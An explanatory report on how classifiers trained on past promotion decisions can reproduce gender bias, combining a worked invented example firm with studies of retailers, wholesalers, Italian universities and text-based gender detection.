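# Gender bias in classifiers trained on past promotion decisions

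## What is a promotion classifier, and what does it learn from?

A promotion classifier is a statistical model that uses an organisation's records about an employee to predict whether that employee will be promoted, or to recommend whether they should be. Its builders train it on the records of people who were considered for promotion in earlier years, each paired with the decision that managers or a promotion board made at the time. In machine learning, a classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, and here the two classes are "promote" and "do not promote".

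Companies, universities and armed forces have all supplied records for such models. Gender bias is a concern because the models are trained with past decisions as the correct answers. If a board passed over women who deserved promotion, a model that fits its records closely may well reproduce that unfairness. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the training data includes.

### Who uses them

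Nobody seems to have counted the employers that run a promotion classifier in this strict sense. The better surveys cover management software more broadly. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises answers from over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of such software, from allocating work schedules to sanctioning poor performance. Promotion is not among the 15, and some of the tools involve no AI. Around 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had software for evaluating workers, compared with an average of 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), based on a representative survey of people of working age, gives a similar picture for Europe: algorithms set the schedules of about 24% of workers,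 while automatic rewarding and benchmarking are much rarer.

Surveys of personnel departments show a similar pattern. SHRM, an American association of HR professionals, found in December 2025 that 39% of its respondents worked in HR functions that had adopted AI. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%, while talent management, which would probably include promotion, was among the least common. In Singapore, 740 of 1,000 employers used AI in HR, according to *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use AI in HR do so* (Salim, 2026). Of those 740, 45% used it in managing performance and 26% in deciding pay. A person had to sign off in 85% of the uses employers described.

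Much higher figures have been published for the use of AI in promotion, but they don't measure the use of promotion classifiers specifically. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, a careers site's survey of 1,342 American managers, reports that six in ten rely on AI for decisions about their staff, and that 77% of those use it for promotions. The tools are mostly general chatbots. The Hill's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs* gives ChatGPT as the first choice of 53% of the managers who use AI, followed by Microsoft's Copilot at nearly 30%. A manager who asks ChatGPT about a subordinate is not using a promotion classifier, because nobody has fitted ChatGPT to that employer's promotion decisions. ChatGPT may well have a gender bias, but that bias would have a different origin and call for different remedies. The Global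 Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026) repeats a figure of 51% for the use of AI in promotion decisions, but the figure comes from HiBob, which sells HR software, and is only weak evidence that the practice is spreading.

Some form of AI probably informs a fair number of promotion decisions in 2026, but models trained on promotion records are visible mainly in research, including work by armed forces. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models and Employee Lifecycle Management* (2022) includes two early examples, both of which used data from Chinese state-owned enterprises.

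### From personnel file to training data

Suppose a company holds one promotion round a year. To turn a past round into training data, an analyst makes a table with one row for each eligible person. Most of the columns are features, the facts about the person that the model may use: years of service, the last few performance ratings, training courses completed, posts held, perhaps the text of the annual review. Another column holds the recorded label, which is 1 if the board promoted the person that year and 0 if not. Someone promoted in their third round contributes one row to each round's table, with labels 0, 0 and 1.

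The features must date from before the decision. If the table includes this year's salary grade, and promotion raises the grade, the model can infer the outcome from the grade. It will then do very well in testing but poorly on people whose cases are still open. The table also leaves out everyone who never became eligible or who resigned before the round, so it doesn't show what happened to women at those earlier stages.

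Numbers such as tenure can go into the table as they are. Software must first convert review text into numbers, either by counting words or by using a language model to turn each review into a long list of values that reflects its content. In one of the studies of a Chinese enterprise, the features that mattered were years of job experience, number of positions held and level in the hierarchy. Unlike these features, ratings and reviews are managers' opinions, often those of the same managers whose views count with the board. Managers also increasingly use AI to help write reviews. In a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, which TechRadar covered in *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?*, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review.

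Real promotion data is messy. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a comparison of tools that build models automatically, used a promotion dataset with more than 54,000 rows. Education and performance ratings were missing for some people, and several numerical columns held extreme values. Only one of the tools, DataRobot, documented in detail how it handled the missing entries. If ratings are missing more often for people on leave, whatever the software fills in affects how the model treats those people.

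### Training, testing and thresholds

Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, each feature gets a weight. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

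Here the x's are the person's features, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The weights start at arbitrary values. The training procedure measures how far the scores are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats until further adjustments stop helping. If past boards promoted people with high ratings more often, the weight on ratings ends up positive. Other methods, such as random forests, which average the predictions of many small decision trees, can pick up more complicated patterns, but they are also trained to match the labels.

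*A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (2023) defines the classifier's target as P(Yᵢ = 1 | Hᵢᵗ), the probability that employee i has the label "promoted" (Y = 1), given that employee's history H over a period t. If the model fits well, a score of 0.3 means that boards promoted about 30% of past candidates with similar files. A variant estimates how long an employee will wait for promotion.

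A flexible enough model can memorise its training records, including their quirks, so a good match on those records proves little. Analysts therefore set aside some of the records, often about a fifth, before training. They then run the trained model on these held-out records and compare its scores with the board's decisions. This is a reasonable test of whether the patterns the model found carry over to new people, but it doesn't test whether the decisions themselves were sound, because the held-out labels come from the same board as the training labels.

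Accuracy, the share of held-out cases that the model gets right, is the most common summary of performance, but it can mislead when promotions are rare. In the dataset of 54,000 rows, the employer had promoted 8.5% of people, so a model that answered no for everybody would be right 91.5% of the time. *A Comprehensive Survey* reports that most machine-learning methods exceed 90% accuracy at predicting promotion, which is hard to judge without knowing how rare promotions were in the data.

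To turn scores into recommendations, someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which the model marks a person as positive. With a threshold of 0.5, a candidate who scores 0.62 is recommended and one who scores 0.35 is not; at 0.3, both are. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies can instead rank everyone and recommend the top candidates until the vacancies are filled, so that the number of vacancies determines the threshold. Either way, the choice is separate from training, and two employers could use the same model with very different results for the people it scores.

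### Predicting the board and judging merit

Past promotion records suit some uses better than others. A workforce planner may want to know how many team leaders will be promoted next spring in order to recruit replacements. For this purpose, the recorded decisions are the right target. If the promotion board is unfair to women, a good forecast should reflect that, because the planner needs to predict the decisions the board will actually make.

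A promotion board that wants advice is instead asking who merits promotion. In this report, "readiness" means whether a person really merited promotion at the time. The table has no column for readiness. The recorded label is a proxy for it, and is good to the extent that past boards recognised readiness. The two questions are easy to confuse. *A Comprehensive Survey* defines its task purely as predicting a recorded promotion, yet it also describes a system with which "we can confirm whether this employee should be promoted", a claim its definition does not support.

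Label bias is a systematic difference between recorded labels and readiness that depends on gender. A board's mistakes produce it only when they affect one gender more than another. The term is narrower than "historical bias", which the *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) uses for the harm done when models reflect historically unfair facts of any kind. For instance, women may be ready less often because they have had fewer chances to gain experience. That is a historical unfairness, but a board that judged everyone's readiness correctly would add no label bias.

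### The example firm

An invented example makes these distinctions easier to handle because we can stipulate who is truly ready for promotion, which no real employer knows. In the example firm, 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for promotion, and 500 of each are ready. The board never promotes anyone who is unready, but it passes over some people who are ready, and it does this to women far more often than to men.

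| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ready | 500 | 500 |
| Ready, and the board promotes them | 400 | 200 |
| Ready, but the board passes them over | 100 | 300 |
| Unready, and the board passes them over | 500 | 500 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the board promotes, or that a model recommends for promotion. For men it is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. For women it is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives the selection-rate ratio:

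selection-rate ratio = 20% / 40% = 0.5

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Many papers call this ratio disparate impact, and others label it by its parts. *Understanding trade-offs in classifier bias with quality-diversity optimization* (2024), which trains classifiers for talent management, lists it as "Fem/Male". One of its samples has promotion rates of 65% for men and 35% for women, a ratio of about 0.54, which is close to the example firm's.

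New York City's rules on automated employment tools use a measure similar to the selection-rate ratio. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. The codified section, *Bias Audit*, covers tools that sort employees under consideration for promotion as well as job applicants. The impact ratio can never exceed 1 because the highest rate is always the denominator, whereas the selection-rate ratio exceeds 1 when women are selected at a higher rate than men. The two ratios are equal for the example firm.

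Neither ratio involves readiness. The label bias appears only in the third and fourth lines of the table, where the board promotes 80% of the ready men and 40% of the ready women. If it had instead promoted 300 ready men and 300 ready women, it would still have made 600 promotions and overlooked 400 people who deserved one. The labels would contain just as many errors but no label bias. In the example firm, a label of 0 means something different for each gender. Of the 600 men with that label, 100 (about 17%) were ready, compared with 300 (37.5%) of the 800 women.

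Another measure, the true positive rate, is the share of people with a positive label whom the model also marks positive. It depends on which label is used. Suppose a model reproduces the example firm's board perfectly and recommends the same 600 people. Measured against the recorded labels, its accuracy is 100%, as is its true positive rate for both men and women. Measured against readiness, its true positive rate is 80% for men and 40% for women, and it is wrong about 400 of the 2,000 people, three quarters of them women. An analyst at the firm could compute only the figures based on the recorded labels.

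The same goes for the gap in selection rates. Another firm might have 1,000 eligible men and 1,000 eligible women, with 500 of the men but only 250 of the women ready for promotion. If its board promoted 80% of the ready people of either gender, it would promote 400 men and 200 women, the same totals as the example firm. Its selection-rate ratio would be 0.5 with no label bias.

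## How can one tell whether past promotion decisions were biased against women?

A gap in promotion rates is a disparity, but it is bias only if equally ready men and women had unequal chances of promotion. Testing for bias always requires a substitute measure of readiness. Researchers mostly use either managers' ratings from before the decision, which are easier to get but much less trustworthy, or people's performance afterwards.

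### Comparing people with the same rating

The usual method is regression. An analyst fits an equation such as

promotion = a × female + b × rating + other terms

where "female" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If the equation leaves out the rating and the other terms, a is simply the raw gap between women and men. With the rating included, a is the gap that remains among people with equal ratings. If a then shrinks to almost nothing, the rating is said to "explain" the gap, and it is tempting to conclude that the promotions were fair.

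That conclusion can be badly wrong. Suppose that managers at the example firm rate everybody's potential as high or low, and that the board promotes exactly those with a high rating. The managers give a high rating to 400 of the 500 ready men, 200 of the 500 ready women, and nobody else. The board then promotes men and women with the same rating at the same rate, so a is zero. Yet the firm has passed over 300 ready women and 100 ready men. Controlling for the rating hides the bias because it comes from the managers instead of the board.

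Other controls carry the same risk. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, analysed over 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found that assignments to lead project teams were crucial in explaining why women early in their careers received fewer promotions. An analyst who compared only people with equal leadership experience would probably find a much smaller gap, but the institution's choice of team leaders may be biased too.

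Dropping the controls doesn't solve the problem, because men and women may actually differ in readiness. The analyst needs to know whether men and women with the same rating are equally likely to be ready. At the example firm, a larger share of the low-rated women than of the low-rated men are ready. If the firm followed its low-rated employees for another year, the women should do better than the men.

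### Potential ratings at a large retailer

Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, ran this kind of check on 29,809 management-track employees of a large retail chain, using records from 2011 to 2015. Each year, supervisors placed every subordinate in a "Nine Box" grid, with three grades each for performance and potential. The performance grade was based on past results, such as sales targets. The potential grade was a forecast of what the person could contribute, and supervisors had little guidance on how to make it. Employees never saw their grades, but managers with a vacancy would often ask the personnel department for people with strong grades.

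The chain promoted 12.62% of men and 10.98% of women a year, a selection-rate ratio of 0.87. Performance grades don't explain the gap, since women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the highest performance grade and 21% less likely to get the lowest. Controlling for performance widened the gap. However, women tended to get lower grades for potential. They were 12% more likely than men to get the lowest potential grade and 28% less likely to get the highest.

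When Benson and colleagues added potential grades to the regression, the gender gap in promotions shrank by 53%. This share depends on the other controls. Potential grades accounted for 33% of the gap that remained among people with the same performance grade, demographic characteristics and location. The *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) attributes 0.9 percentage points of the raw 1.635-point gap to women's lower potential grades. Women's better performance grades should have narrowed the gap by about 0.16 points.

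Women's later performance suggests that their lower potential grades were inaccurate, and so don't justify half the gap. A year later, women had higher performance grades than men who had started with the same performance and potential grades. This was also true among people promoted during that year. The difference reported in the appendix is small, about 0.03 on the three-point scale, or roughly a fifth of the difference between people with high and low potential grades. But if the lower potential grades had been accurate, there should have been no difference. Women were also less likely to leave the company. Even so, their next potential grades were again lower than those of comparable men.

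Performance grades are managers' opinions too, and managers may have inflated women's. Benson and colleagues reply that inflated grades couldn't have consoled women, who never saw them, and that a better performance grade raised men's and women's chances of promotion by similar amounts. Their best evidence is sales figures, which the company measured against centrally set goals rather than by managers' opinions. Among the 1,062 workers with both sales figures and Nine Box grades, women did better than men on sales and had higher performance grades, but lower potential grades.

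The summary published with the *Data and Code for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) names two reasons managers underrated women's potential, strategic retention and stereotyping. Managers seem to have given higher potential grades to people they feared losing, and men passed over for promotion were 32% more likely than usual to leave, compared with 12% for women. But retention can't be the main reason, because the company's own ratings of who might leave account for only 12–14% of the gap in potential grades.

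CPA Practice Advisor's *Gender Influences How Managers Evaluate an Employee’s Past Performance and Future Potential* describes an experiment relevant to the stereotyping explanation. Researchers gave experienced business professionals identical information about a fictional high performer, with either a man's or a woman's name and picture. Participants attributed the man's success more to ability and the woman's more to luck or effort. Because the records were identical, a difference in readiness can't explain this result. The experiment doesn't show how often real promotion boards reason this way.

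The retailer study also includes an outcome test, based on an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a company holds women to a higher standard, the women who barely meet it should perform better after promotion than the men who barely meet theirs. To find these marginal cases, Benson and colleagues used years when the company was promoting unusually many people with the same job title at its other sites, because some people promoted in such years would otherwise have missed out. Among them, women later earned higher performance grades than men. This is the least certain result in the study. The appendix gives estimates of 0.034 for women (standard error 0.027) and −0.018 for men (standard error 0.021). The difference is only about 1.5 times its own standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

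An outcome test can also miss bias altogether. The example firm never promotes anyone who is unready, so if it recorded only whether each promotion worked out, it would find a 100% success rate for both men and women. The people it wronged would not appear in these records because it passed them over.

Potential grades still predicted later performance, even among people with equal performance grades. Benson and colleagues estimated that if the company ignored both gender and potential grades, the gap in promotion rates would fall from 1.7 to 0.6 points, but the people it promoted would perform worse on average. They also estimated that raising the potential grades of top-performing women would close the gap and improve expected performance, although managers who anticipated the adjustment could cancel it by grading women lower.

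### The same gap at a wholesaler

The best counter-evidence from a company comes from *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues, 2026), which covers 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesaler whose managers had rated them in 2021. The company later promoted 4.38% of the men and 3.78% of the women, a ratio of 0.86, almost the same as the retailer's. Once the researchers controlled for either performance or potential ratings, gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on promotion. A given rating also predicted promotion about equally well for men and women.

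This is good evidence that the people who decided on promotions at the wholesaler didn't treat equally rated men and women very differently. It is much weaker evidence about whether the ratings themselves were biased. Men averaged 1.65 and women 1.50 on the three-point scale for potential, while their performance ratings were almost identical (2.42 and 2.40 on a four-point scale). The example firm's biased managers would produce roughly this pattern, but so would accurate managers if the women really had less potential. The study doesn't follow people's later performance to find out which explanation is right.

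Some evidence supports an innocent explanation. The difference in potential ratings was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed each of the 43 subsidiaries its own average, so part of it may reflect which subsidiaries women work in. Kordsmeyer and colleagues also call the gap in promotion rates negligible by conventional effect-size standards. That is a little misleading, because their measure is bound to be small when promotions are this rare, and a woman's chance of promotion was still about 14% lower than a man's.

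### Italian universities

Universities are easier to study in one respect, because professors' ranks and publications are often public. d'Aloisio, D'Angelo and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Gender Fairness in the Software Engineering Academic Landscape*, combined Italian ministry records with publication databases, partly with the aim of training a classifier on the combined data. They calculated the selection-rate ratio for promotions from researcher (roughly an assistant professor) to associate professor and from associate to full professor.

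| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Informatics, researcher to associate | 0.9 | almost 1 |
| Informatics, associate to full | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Software engineering, researcher to associate | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Software engineering, associate to full | 0.7 | almost 0.8 |

d'Aloisio and colleagues describe these ratios as measures of bias, but they are measures of disparity, and of an indirect kind. The positive label is the rank a person holds that year, whenever they reached it. A ratio of 0.65 means that, among associate and full professors taken together, the share of women who were full professors was 65% of the share of men. Someone who became a full professor twenty years ago counts as much as someone promoted last spring. If the women are younger on average, the ratio will be low even when current promotions are fair. Nor does a ratio near 1 show "a nearly complete absence of bias", as the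 paper has it, because the women may have been better qualified.

The longer journal version, *Uncovering gender gap in academia* (D'Angelo, d'Aloisio and colleagues, 2024), partly controls for research output by separating people in the top quarter for publications and citations from everyone else. In informatics, the overall ratio for the step to associate professor was almost 1, or near parity, in 2022, but the ratio within the top group had fallen to about 0.7. A single cut-off is a crude control, however, and citations may also reflect bias.

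The software engineering figures are weak evidence because they cover only 117 people, 18 of them women. The ratio for the step to full professor rose to 0.95 in 2020 before falling back. The top group never had more than two women, and in some years the ratio was zero.

The informatics data are puzzling too, and may well include other sciences. The stated definition of informatics covers two of the ministry's research areas, (1) mathematics and informatics and (2) industrial and information engineering. Negri and Mezzetti's *Gender disparities in career progression in Italian academia* reports that those areas had 10,832 scholars at the end of 2023, about 24% of them women. The informatics dataset has 29,568 records, 35% of them for women.

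Two studies of Italian academia as a whole look at promotions instead of ranks. Negri and Mezzetti followed careers from 2000 to 2023 and found that women waited longer than men to be promoted. The step from tenured assistant to associate professor took women 10.9 years and men 9.8, and the step to full professor took women 8.0 years and men 7.4. They did not control for publications because they reasoned that anyone who has reached a rank has the minimum qualifications to apply for the next.

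*Who Decides Matters* (Brunetti, Fabretti and Zoli, 2024) examined promotions within almost 600 university departments between 2013 and 2021. In an average department and year, 9.7% of female assistant professors were promoted to associate professor, compared with 11% of male ones, and 3.4% of female associate professors were promoted to full professor, compared with 4.5% of male ones. Women's promotion rate was about 0.88 times men's at the first step and 0.76 times at the second, so the relative gap is again wider at the higher step.

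One can also check whether women's promotion rates vary with who decides, as Brunetti and colleagues did for Italian university departments. Associate and full professors together decide whether to open an associate post, while full professors alone decide on full professorships. A public competition follows, but someone already at the university wins in 97% of cases. Where women's share of the deciding professors was ten percentage points higher, women's yearly promotion rate was about 2.4 points higher for associate posts and 1 point higher for full professorships. These differences are large relative to the average rates of 9.7% and 3.4%.

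This correlation can't establish that men on these boards hold women back, because a department that has long treated women well will have more senior women as a result. The main regressions also use women's promotion rate as the outcome without comparing it with men's, so they don't directly show that the gap is narrower where more women decide. The retailer study gives another reason for caution. The gender gap in potential grades was smaller under female managers, but these managers gave everyone lower grades.

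### Who puts themselves forward

A gap can also arise apart from the promotion decisions, if fewer women apply or more of them turn promotions down. The retailer's records don't include declined offers, but the gap was much larger for promotions that involved moving to another state. Women were 62% less likely than men to take one of these, and potential grades accounted for only 12% of that gap. Family circumstances may well explain much of the rest. For promotions within the same state, which were 90% of the total, women were 10% less likely to advance, and potential grades accounted for 77% of the gap.

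Brunetti and colleagues conclude from earlier research that women's reluctance to compete and differences in productivity explain only part of the promotion gap in Italy. One of the studies they cite, their own, controlled for both factors and still found that women were 4 percentage points less likely than men to become associate professors at their own university, and about 8 points less likely to become full professors. The gap was up to six times smaller when the promotion came with a move to another university.

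Differences in who applies for promotion can create label bias in the training data even when the board is fair. Suppose that the example firm's board considers only people who apply. All 500 ready men apply, but only 250 of the ready women do, and the board promotes 80% of the ready applicants of either gender. It promotes 400 men and 200 women, as before. The 250 ready women who never applied all have a recorded label of 0, so a table of everyone eligible has the same label bias as if the board had passed them over, while a table of only applicants does not. The firm could tell whether the board passed these women over or they never applied only if it had kept a record of who applied. Even then, the record wouldn't show whether the women didn't apply because they didn't want promotion or because they expected the board to turn them down.

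## How does a classifier reproduce a gender gap in its training records?

A classifier reproduces a gender gap because it is trained to match past promotion decisions, and the gap is in those decisions. The gap can enter the classifier's scores in four ways. The training data may include gender itself. It may include proxies, which are features such as career breaks that carry information about gender even when gender is excluded. It may include ratings or review text that already understate women's readiness for promotion. Or it may include so few women that the model fits them poorly.

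### What minimising error does

Most training methods use log loss to measure how far a model's scores are from the labels. If a person's score is s, the loss is −ln(s) when the board promoted that person and −ln(1 − s) when it did not. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the board promoted the person and 2.30 if it did not. The training procedure searches for the weights with the smallest total loss.

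Suppose that n people have identical features and that the board promoted k of them. The model has no way of telling these people apart, so they all get the same score, and their total loss is

L(s) = −k ln(s) − (n − k) ln(1 − s)

This total is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when k/s = (n − k)/(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = k/n

So the best score for these people is the share of them that the board promoted. At the example firm, the board promoted 200 of the 500 ready women, so their best score is 0.4 if the model can pick them out. If the model instead gave them 0.8, the share of ready men the board promoted, their total loss would rise from about 337 to 527. Readiness isn't in the formula, so the higher score counts as an error and training lowers it.

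Few real employees have identical files, so models pool people with similar files. A simple method such as logistic regression can only approximate the share of each group that was promoted. But the model still learns whatever pattern the board followed, including patterns that no board member intended or noticed.

### Three models for the example firm

To see how this affects recommendations, assume that the example firm's ready employees are exactly those who passed a certain internal course, and that the table records who passed. No real employer has a feature this good, but assuming one lets the models identify every ready person, so any gender gap in their recommendations must come from the labels. All three models below use a threshold of 0.5 and give unready people a score of 0.

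The first model uses the course and gender. Ready men score 400/500 = 0.8 and ready women score 200/500 = 0.4. The model therefore recommends all 500 ready men and no women, which lowers the selection-rate ratio from the board's 0.5 to 0.

For the second model, the firm deletes gender from the table, and nothing else in the table is related to gender. The model therefore cannot distinguish the 500 ready men from the 500 ready women. The board promoted 600 of these 1,000 people, so the model gives each of them a score of 0.6 and recommends them all, and the ratio is 1.

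The third model also leaves out gender, but the table now records whether each person has unbroken service, meaning they have never taken a career break. Among both those who are ready and those who are not, 90% of the men and 50% of the women have unbroken service. The board ignored career breaks in its decisions.

| Ready employees | Men | Women | Promoted by the board | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
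| Unbroken service | 450 | 250 | 360 + 100 = 460 | 460/700 = 0.657 |
| Career break | 50 | 250 | 40 + 100 = 140 | 140/300 = 0.467 |

This model recommends the 450 men and 250 women with unbroken service. It selects 45% of the men and 25% of the women, a ratio of 0.556, which is only slightly better than the board's. A career break lowers a candidate's score because most of the ready people who took one are women, whom the board promoted less often. The model also does not recommend the 50 ready men who took a break, although the board promoted such men as often as other ready men.

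| | Men selected | Women selected | Selection-rate ratio | Agrees with recorded labels | Agrees with readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100% | 80% |
| Model with gender | 500 | 0 | 0 | 85% | 75% |
| Model without gender, no proxy | 500 | 500 | 1 | 80% | 100% |
| Model without gender, with proxy | 450 | 250 | 0.556 | 81% | 85% |

An analyst who ranked the three models by accuracy on held-out records would put the one that recommends no women first and the one that correctly identifies everyone who is ready for promotion last.

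### How strong a proxy has to be

Unbroken service is a fairly strong proxy for gender at the example firm. Someone who guessed "man" for everyone with unbroken service and "woman" for everyone else would be right about 70% of employees.

Suppose that 75% of the women had unbroken service instead of 50%. The same guess would be right only 57.5% of the time. Ready people with a career break would score 90/175 = 0.514, just above the threshold, so the model would recommend every ready person and the ratio would be 1. If 65% of the women had unbroken service, the guess would be right 62.5% of the time, ready people with a break would score 0.489, below the threshold, and the ratio would drop to 0.72. Deleting gender works in this example only when the proxy is weak, and a small change in the proxy's strength can determine whether it works. Real tables also contain many features related to gender,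 such as working hours and job titles, and several weak proxies can combine into a strong one.

Career breaks are a realistic worry because women take more of them than men. In Onrec's *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace* (2026), the chief operating officer of FDM Group warns that screening tools may disadvantage women returning to work, but this is an executive's opinion and not evidence of how often this happens.

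Some evidence comes from real promotions. Anderson, Bjarnadóttir and Ross, in *There Are No Colorblind Models in a Colorful World*, used records of about 5,800 employees in the IT department of the US Veterans Administration, roughly 75% of them men. They counted employees as promoted if they moved up a pay grade with a raise of more than 10% between early 2005 and early 2006, as about 7% did. They then trained a model without gender as an input and used it to pick 10% of employees for a hypothetical management course. Men were much more likely than women to be picked.

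When Anderson and colleagues added gender to the model, men had 23% higher odds of promotion (the chance of promotion divided by the chance of no promotion) than similar women. They treat this as a sign that the gender-blind model could entrench a bias. That is plausible, but the analysis can't show whether it is true. They mention that the model may have been missing information such as annual reviews. The 23% also doesn't show how much of the gender-blind model's gap came from proxies for gender and how much came from real differences in, for example, education.

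### Why thresholds widen the gap

Thresholds caused much of the gender gap in the models' decisions at the example firm. If the firm instead held a lottery, with each person's score as their chance of promotion, the model with gender would promote about 400 men and 200 women, as the board did. The model with the proxy would promote about 319 men and 281 women, a ratio of 0.88. Its scores are more equal than the board's decisions because a career break is only a rough guide to gender. The threshold lowers the ratio from 0.88 to 0.556 because it promotes everyone who scores 0.657 and no one who scores 0.467.

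A threshold has this effect when it falls between the scores of two sets of people with different shares of women. If the firm lowered the threshold to 0.3, both models would recommend every ready person, and both ratios would be 1. Ranking people instead of using a threshold doesn't avoid the problem. With 600 vacancies, the model that uses gender would rank all 500 ready men first and leave 100 places for the 500 ready women, so its ratio would be 0.2.

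Small differences in scores can matter for the same reason. *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, tested six large language models on résumés for 98 occupations. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the models scored women about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women. In a simulated first screening round, women in those occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to get through. Carlos Carrasco Farré, an AI professor quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), says the score differences are small but can decide who makes the cut.

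Women had an advantage of about the same size in occupations where they hold more than 80% of jobs, and Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports an average gap near zero across all occupations. These language models are not promotion classifiers, but the arithmetic of cut-offs is the same for any kind of score.

### Gender in professional text

Removing gender from a performance review or a recommendation letter is much harder than deleting a gender column, because so many words are weak proxies for gender. The best-known failure involved hiring. Anderson and colleagues recount that Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening tool after finding that it penalised phrases like "women's chess team". Amazon's engineers had trained the tool on past candidates for technical jobs, who were mostly men.

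De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, measured how well a model can guess a person's gender from a biography after explicit gender markers are deleted. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained models to predict each person's occupation from the text. In one version of the text, they deleted first names and 11 words such as "she", "his" and "Mr". They then trained a separate model to guess gender from what was left, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. A simple method based on which words appear was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

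Part of this result arises because the list of deleted words was short. The words that most helped the neural network guess gender included "husband", "mother" and "women", which an analyst could easily delete too. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that many ordinary words were slightly more common in one gender's biographies, and concluded that deleting all of them would not be feasible. They compare the problem to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender.

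The occupation models made some use of this leftover information. When names and pronouns were removed, the network that predicted occupations put more weight on the word "women". Deletion narrowed the gaps in true positive rates between men and women with almost no loss of accuracy, but some large gaps remained, and they still tended to favour whichever gender was already more common in the occupation. The labels in this study were people's stated occupations, so label bias can't explain the gaps. Label bias in promotion records makes any hint of gender more useful to a model, because gender then helps to predict the label.

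Removing gender cues more thoroughly can make an applicant's gender much harder to detect. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced names with neutral markers, then changed every male term on a long list, such as "father" and "fraternity", to its female equivalent. Before they changed these terms, a language model identified the applicant's gender almost perfectly. Afterwards, the best of three models was right about 63% of the time.

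It is misleading to describe this accuracy as well above chance, as Alexander and colleagues do, because men were the subject of 69% of the letters and a model that always answered "male" would have been right more often. Accuracy by gender is a better guide. The best model correctly identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57%, compared with 50% for a model that ignores the text. The text therefore gives a weak signal of gender. For instance, "delightful" and "humanitarian" pointed towards women, and "combat" and "humble" towards men. Masking the most predictive nouns, verbs and adjectives barely lowered the 57% average.

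Letters for one medical speciality probably reveal less about gender than most text does, because the applicants have similar training and the letters follow similar conventions. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger signal in 6.9 million Chinese résumés from many lines of work. A neural network that read applicants' summaries of their experience identified gender with 80% accuracy. Among men and women matched on occupation, degree and age, accuracy fell to 72%, so some of the signal came from men and women doing different jobs. Gender was also harder to predict for people with higher degrees. The text read by a promotion board that compares people in the same grade and profession might therefore contain a weaker signal than the text on a general recruitment site, though 72% is still slightly higher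 than the accuracy of predicting gender from career breaks at the example firm.

The closest experiment to the three models above comes from recruitment. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 synthetic résumés. Each had two suitability scores, one unbiased and one that the dataset's creators had biased by gender. They trained models only on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would have to, and used the unbiased ones to check the results. The models received short biographies as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that language models produce from text.

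With the original biographies, the top 100 candidates in the test data included only 19 to 25 women, depending on which of nine embeddings the model used. Without names, pronouns and titles, the less numerous gender, presumably still women, filled 40 to 48 places. The models also found more of the women who belonged in the top 100 according to the unbiased scores. The share found rose from 35–47% to 61–71%, compared with 78–86% for the equivalent men.

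Although a separate model could still identify gender 74.5–80.2% of the time, removing explicit references narrowed the gap considerably without closing it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also chose their models' settings partly to make men's and women's scores more alike, so the gaps might well have been larger if they had aimed only for accuracy. Real résumés are also messier than synthetic ones and may contain other proxies for gender.

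AI can add signs of gender to text as well as detect them. For *Automating inequality?*, researchers asked the six language models to write 35,280 résumés and randomly varied the gender in the request. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the requested gender 81% of the time. The résumés for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which Antipov notes rarely help anyone get promoted.

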